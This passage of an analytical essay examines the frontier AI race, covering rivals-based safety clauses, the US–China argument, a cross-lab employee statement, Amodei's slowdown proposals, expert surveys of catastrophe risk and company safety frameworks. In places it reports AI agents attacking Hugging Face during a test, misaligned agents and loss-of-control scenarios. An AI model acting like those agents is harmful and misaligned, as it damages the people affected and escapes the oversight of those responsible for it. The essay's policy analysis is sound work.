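w(b − a) + (1 − w)d > h

In the unfavourable case above, d would have to be about three percentage points, so rivals' risk would have to fall from 20% to about 17%. Amodei's stories about recruits make some influence plausible, but they come from an interested party and don't show how large that influence is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also drawing others into a race to superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without being in the lead.

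Even if the condition holds, it justifies taking part but not going as fast as possible. A developer can stay in the race and use some of its lead to work on safety. The condition also assumes that the careful developer stays careful. If competition leads the developer to relax its safeguards, a moves towards b and the benefit disappears.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies often assess a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. This is usually sensible, since a model that only repeats what anyone can find in a library adds little danger. The method becomes a problem when companies compare their model with a rival's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, covered 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. It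 found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set more conditions. It would have to confirm the rival's lapse rigorously, conclude that its own change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Google DeepMind allowed itself to secure a model less strictly if the model was no more capable than public models with weaker security.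 Meta's critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not occur without its particular model.

To use such a clause properly, a company has to know how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how lowering its own protections would change the total risk. Companies struggle to determine how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards although it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold requiring them.

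Whether the total risk stays the same also depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist who can already get help from one badly guarded model may gain little from another, provided they know about the first, can easily switch to it and can't achieve more by using both. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people using unsafe models, so each company that relaxes its safeguards exposes more people. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues note that two models, each with a 1% chance of causing an incident, could double the probability of one occurring compared with a single model.

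A hypothetical example shows how the clauses can lead companies to weaken their safeguards in turn. Five developers begin with strict safeguards. One relaxes them and adds two percentage points to the yearly risk of a serious accident. Each of the other four then relaxes a little and adds half a point, a small increase compared with the first company's. The total risk has risen by four points, half of it from companies whose policies allowed only small increases. All five now have weaker safeguards, and the next company to relax will start from that lower level. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's would slow this process, but OpenAI could still weaken them as the rival weakened its own.

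Williams and colleagues analyse what the policies permit, and don't report that a company has used such a clause. They object that the least responsible developer could set the standard for everyone. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also compare developers relying on these clauses to asbestos mine operators who blame each other for a worker's cancer. Some courts would hold every operator liable, even if removing any single mine would not have prevented the illness.

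Anthropic has since taken the reasoning about rivals further by dropping a pledge to pause development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

### The argument about China

Governments reason about rival countries the way companies reason about rival companies. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead will shape the rules for it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese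 models.

A Chinese government that also fears losing control of AI might accept limits that bind both sides, though Bessent treats it as settled that China would carry on. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, proposes a way to test this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to. The United States would risk losing part of its short lead, but it can't find out what China would accept without making an offer.

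Bessent also assumes that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model might not bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and much else. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

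A country gains from winning the AI race only if it can control what it builds. If alignment is fairly easy, an obedient and very capable AI could give China real power over others, and Americans would have reason to fear that. If alignment is very hard, a superintelligence built in California may be as dangerous to Americans as one built in Beijing. People who say both that AI might kill everyone and that America must build it first therefore rely on a middle case, in which alignment is hard enough to need great care but easy enough to solve within a lead of several months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

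### The employees' statement

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). On 28 July employees of several developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

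The AI workers' statement, which appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the workers, said they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list from the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224. Mowshowitz quotes an early tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic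 staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The tally divided signatures by the number of people who listed the company as an employer on LinkedIn, so it may understate support among researchers.

The list is good evidence that people close to the work take loss of control seriously and believe in the collective action problem. It is weaker evidence that their employers would accept a brake, because the statement committed no company to anything. Nate Soares of MIRI accused the signatories of "softpedaling", objecting to the opening remark that a better future is "not guaranteed". He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz also wishes the opening remark had been stronger, but he defends the statement's cautious wording overall because it let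 people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei went further than the employees and called for an immediate slowdown. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him that a more capable group of AI agents with similarly bad alignment could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that developers could now use the time.

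His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step whether or not others followed.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
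3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps fit the problem well because evaluators could give each company some assurance that its rivals were keeping their promises. That assurance matters most if the companies keep racing because they distrust each other. Altman and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, both responded favourably.

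The criticism was mainly about who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that governments require those supervisors and that banks face heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on the industry and work beside much better-paid staff may hope to join it, and he compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. An evaluator with no power to punish can still tell the public about a broken promise, but only if the company lets it see and publish enough.

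Antitrust law may also make it hard for companies to coordinate. It exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement to limit progress could look much like a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A law that set the same limit on the pace of development for every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree on one themselves.

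### What has happened since

Both leading companies have held back some work on their own. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, it announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted to strengthen security and alignment and was not responding to a specific incident. These decisions count against the strongest version of the race argument, that no company can slow down at all unless the others do.

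They don't show that a company could slow down for long. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that, because other research continues during the delay, it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. A delay can therefore set a company back substantially while postponing the danger very little. However, his estimate covers only how much later the danger arrives, and Anthropic may also use the six weeks to make the model safer.

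Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Amodei proposes that the law require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will experiment with 14 days. Lifland's group estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

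Amodei also wants laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. The US government has not gone that far. President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China, and David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). But the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, though neither measure yet stops a developer from going faster than its rivals.

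### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

If a company says it could slow down only under a rule that applied to everyone, it has good reason to support such a rule. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". Axios reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

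OpenAI's representatives have also said that developers need independent auditors. A company can favour audits and still object to a particular bill, say because it is badly drafted or because each state might set different rules. But if the company blocks state bills while Congress passes nothing, it keeps the freedom to race that it says it would like everyone to give up. In OpenAI's defence, its spokesperson told the Associated Press that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and cited the company's pause in training.

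The accusation does not apply equally to every developer. Anthropic says it has called for regulation for years, and Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt in Congress to block state AI regulation without passing a federal law in its place. He now wants federal law to set mainly a minimum standard that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with it. Karpf suspects that Anthropic supports only rules that would give it an advantage, such as compulsory testing of a kind it already does. He may be right, but a rule that suits Anthropic can still hold its rivals to a higher standard. A law that made Anthropic wait longer than it had chosen to would be a harder test of its support for regulation.

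## How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Any calculation about whether to build, wait or race needs a probability of catastrophe. Since no theory or accident record supplies one, people rely on surveys of AI researchers, predictions by skilled forecasters, and estimates that well-known people give in interviews.

### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace has led the best-known survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In it, researchers estimate the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

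The results of the 2024 round came out in September 2026. It covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), more than half put the probability at 10% or higher. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents did so, depending on the wording, so concern may have risen a good deal in a year or hardly at all. The 2024 answers also predate the events of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

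Most of the researchers invited to take the survey didn't answer it. The *FAQ* on methods from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, gives a response rate of 15% for 2023, when the group invited about 20,000 people. It mentions "tens of thousands" of non-respondents in 2024, which suggests a rate below 10%.

If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will overstate how worried researchers are. Suppose half of the respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, but such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. The true share would then be a third. If they were three times as likely, it would be a quarter, which is still a lot of researchers.

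The bias may not be so large. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers offered payment to attract people with no special interest in it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers that seems at first to contradict these findings. When asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

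The response rate was even lower, at about 4% of those invited. The two surveys can both be right, because someone may think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The rival survey is good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' thinking, but it didn't ask how likely they think extinction is.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability because doing so implies that they have privileged knowledge of the future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they at least disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The data support this modest claim.

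### How much the wording matters

The 2023 round used three versions of the extinction question and assigned them to respondents at random. The first was about AI advances in general, the second about human inability to control advanced AI, and the third about AI advances within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% for the first version and 10% for the second. The second should be no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction.

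Answers about timing depend even more on how the question is worded. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers in the same survey gave dates more than 69 years apart for the "full automation of labor" and for machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

The most extreme example comes from Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's extinction estimates were almost a million times lower than estimates given as percentages. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, as far as it knows, and that people who meant a tiny number would have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is a fair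 defence against the charge that everyone misunderstood the survey, but it doesn't explain why changing the format would change answers so much.

Estimates depend just as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Their median estimate was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

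### Forecasters and their record

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of AI specialists with those of superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually well. The median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Months of structured argument between the two groups barely narrowed the gap.

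Superforecasters have a poor record on AI, though their forecasting skill still gives their estimates some weight. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed that in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

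The institute's panel of experts made a similar mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved using AI in November 2026. One early success can't refute a probability, but it fits the pattern Todd describes.

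The superforecasters expected slower AI progress than has occurred, which gave them less reason to fear a catastrophe this century, so their 0.38% estimate is probably too low by their own reasoning. It is harder to say how much too low, because the risk also depends on whether people could control a very capable system, and nobody has a record of predicting that. Company leaders predicted the speed of progress more accurately, but this doesn't make their catastrophe estimates accurate.

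### What well-known people say

The table gives some of the best-known personal estimates, as reported by Alexander, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Person | Estimate | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of deep learning | 10–50% | AI destroys humanity | 2023 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | 2023 |
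| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, with no time limit | Reported October 2026 |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | September 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | AI kills everyone | Reported October 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not further defined | Reported September 2026 |

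These numbers measure different things. Some people use "doom" to mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Amodei's "catastrophic outcome" could be much less than extinction. Williams's 70% assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so he could still expect humanity to survive.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe depend on how low the threshold is set. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and counted as catastrophic any outcome with, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030 if things went on as usual. But a single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so these estimates don't measure the chance of extinction.

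Hinton, who has since narrowed his range to 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Unlike an insurer's estimate of the chance of a house fire, which is based on thousands of fires, an estimate of the chance of catastrophe reflects how convincing one person finds a chain of arguments. It can never be checked against repeated outcomes to see whether 10% was closer to the truth than 1%.

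Some critics suspect that company leaders give high estimates to make their products seem powerful, or to promote rules that would shut out competitors. Alexander replies that Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that academics with nothing to sell are just as worried. This refutes the idea that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is correct. LeCun, who isn't worried, also runs an AI company.

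### The case that catastrophe is far-fetched

Newport disputes the first step of the argument. He says nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. In his view, the companies hide this gap behind recursive self-improvement, an idea from the 1960s that lets them skip the technical details by assuming AI will work them out. If the companies carry on as they are, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

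Many researchers have shared his doubts about larger models. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey predates the advances of 2026, and Todd's scoring is a reason to be wary of such judgements. Newport's point about self-improvement is also weaker now, because Amodei attributes the faster progress since the summer mainly to AI that helps build its successors.

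Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that a dangerous acceleration would only require AI to match the best AI researchers, not every human ability, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Newport can reply that more researchers, even tireless ones, may not find the missing ideas, and nobody can settle in advance whether they would.

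Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more moderate case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended tasks. They also argue that AI's effects on the world will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change.

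Slow adoption would give society time to notice and correct problems. This helps with harms that spread as businesses and governments come to rely on AI, but less with a system that does damage without anyone adopting it. Hugging Face, for example, didn't choose to use the agents that attacked it. AI's weaker performance on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones is more reassuring, since taking power from humanity would be about as open-ended as a task can be. However, breaking into computers has a checkable result, so a model could become dangerous at hacking while remaining clumsy at open-ended tasks.

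### If nobody knows the odds

Critics of the companies reply that the wide range of experts' estimates, from almost zero to almost certain, supports their original claim that nobody knows the odds. Bengio concludes that people should demand very strong evidence before deciding that there is nothing to worry about.

The estimates vary partly because people are estimating different events over different periods, but much of the spread reflects real ignorance about the risk. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions about AI, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

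When experts disagree this much, even a small chance that the pessimists are right raises the overall estimate. Suppose you are 90% sure that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, but allow a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 20%. Your estimate should then be 0.1 × 20% = 2%, which is the most that Scott Aaronson would accept for the whole of AI development. Similarly, the median answer to the most broadly worded survey question in 2023 was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. Anyone who trusts all the respondents equally should use the mean.

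But if ignorance is all that supports this reasoning, it applies to too many dangers. Nobody can put an exact figure on the chance that tiny self-copying robots will consume the planet either, and hardly anyone would halt an industry over it. A 10% estimate needs arguments and evidence behind it. There are some for AI: developers can't read the rules their models have learned, agents attacked a real company during a test, and firms openly intend to build something more capable than people. These are reasons to take the pessimists seriously, though they can't establish whether the probability is 2% or 50%.

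Uncertainty about the odds is therefore as much a reason to doubt the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, as to doubt anyone who rules it out. LeCun says any estimate is a wild guess, yet he is confident enough to rank the odds far below those of nuclear war.

The two sides aren't in the same position, though, because only the developers are imposing the risk. A critic needs to show only that the danger is credible, while a developer, as Häggström argues, should have to show that it is small. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". Readers can agree with him without knowing whether his estimate or Kokotajlo's is more accurate.

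### What the public says

Researchers also seem to want a slower pace. In a new survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

American polls from autumn 2026 also found widespread concern about AI. In September, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In a poll reported in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), over 90% said it was important for the country to set up guardrails for AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about scientific advances but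 worried about jobs. In October, the polling centre AP-NORC found that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

All four polls appeared within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the publicity that followed, so some of the alarm may fade. But the public was more cautious than researchers even before then. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of the researchers they surveyed thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. This supports Charles Jones's suspicion that people who build AI tolerate more risk than the people who will live with it.

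These polls make it hard to claim that the public has agreed to the present pace. They don't show that people refuse all risk, since someone who wants to slow down may still accept some danger later for the sake of new medicines. To learn more about consent, pollsters would have to ask about specific trade-offs, such as whether people would accept a 1% chance of extinction for a cure for cancer, and how many years they would wait to halve that chance. Even then, a phone poll is not a vote, and an American poll leaves out about 96% of the people who would share the risk.

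## What the companies' safety policies commit them to

AI companies respond to calls for more caution by pointing to their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since published their own. If a framework is strict and the company follows it, the charge that the company is going ahead without adequate safeguards is much weaker.

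### From a named danger to a decision

A framework starts from a danger the company can describe in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, covers four such dangers. One is that a model might help someone make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the capability threshold for this danger if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

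The company then tests its models against the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic measured how much its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices and how well it could do the work of acquiring a pathogen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023.

A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. To reduce the risk from biological weapons, Anthropic uses a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The main part is a group of classifiers, separate AI programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also limits which customers can have exemptions, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) and protects the model from theft.

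Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff write a risk report, which estimates the danger that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission, but they need approval from both only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

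The decision whether to go ahead usually rests with people who work for the company that would profit from it. Anthropic has added some checks. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow much the same sequence. The table compares their policies, as METR recorded them in December 2025, with Anthropic's current one.

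| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| Dangers covered | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
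| First threshold for biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Holding a model back | Promised only for models past the automated-research threshold, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals all have strong safeguards | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; at the highest level, the same applies to development | Includes conditions for halting both release and development |

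OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so the standard doesn't loosen as models improve. If a company compared each model with the previous one, every small advance could look harmless. But none of the three biological thresholds includes a number.

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions of the policy promised to keep assessing them, but Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026 without explanation. The policy covers only the most severe risks, and Anthropic may have concluded that hacking is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That judgement looks less sound after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer.

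### What reviewers found in the documents

METR checked the 12 published policies for nine common elements. All 12 mention safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to testing in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. Without that commitment, a company could place a model below a threshold because its testers didn't try hard enough to bring out those abilities. In METR's count, a vague sentence can count as much as a detailed rule.

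SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, graded AI companies' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The nonprofit scored every company on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

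The companies scored worst in areas that matter to the charge of gambling. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. On loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do and few safeguards that were ready to use. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

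The scores are low partly because the companies are measured against aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where matching the best practices would earn 75% and the median is 20%. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough, so the field's youth does little to excuse the low governance scores.

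The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' other safety practices as well as their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in it. No company scored above C+ in the winter 2025 edition. The institute is not a neutral grader, since it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but its grades are consistent with SaferAI's scores.

Scoring a safety policy shows what outsiders could hold a company to, which may differ from what the company does. In August 2026 Anthropic, SaferAI's top scorer, disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Reading the policy would not have revealed this. Scores also miss cases where companies do more than they promised.

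Outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to "consider" something, the way they could with a precise promise. Stelling and colleagues found wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of the companies' safety frameworks, often for the most important decisions, such as pausing development. They conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

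### The promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Reviewers look for this kind of precise promise.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception into its clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

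On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, a complete rewrite. In its announcement of the new version (2026), the company gave three reasons:

1. Test results were too ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company could still add safeguards as a precaution, but it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
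2. Governments had moved slowly, and politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.
3. A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels of danger. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

These are good reasons to expect that Anthropic would have found the promise very hard to keep, but not to think that going ahead is safe. A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous, and can't build the safeguards a dangerous model would need, is in exactly the situation in which it had promised to pause.

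The case for dropping the promise therefore depends on the claim that things get worse if one developer stops while others continue. Anthropic relies on that claim in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), but concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

Version 3.0 replaced the promise with two lists for each danger, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet both. For automated research, it thinks the industry would need a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research but sets no date by which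 it must be secure against such a theft.

Anthropic lists both what it thinks the danger requires and the lesser amount it is willing to guarantee. The difference is a useful admission, because critics usually have to argue that a company's safeguards fall short.

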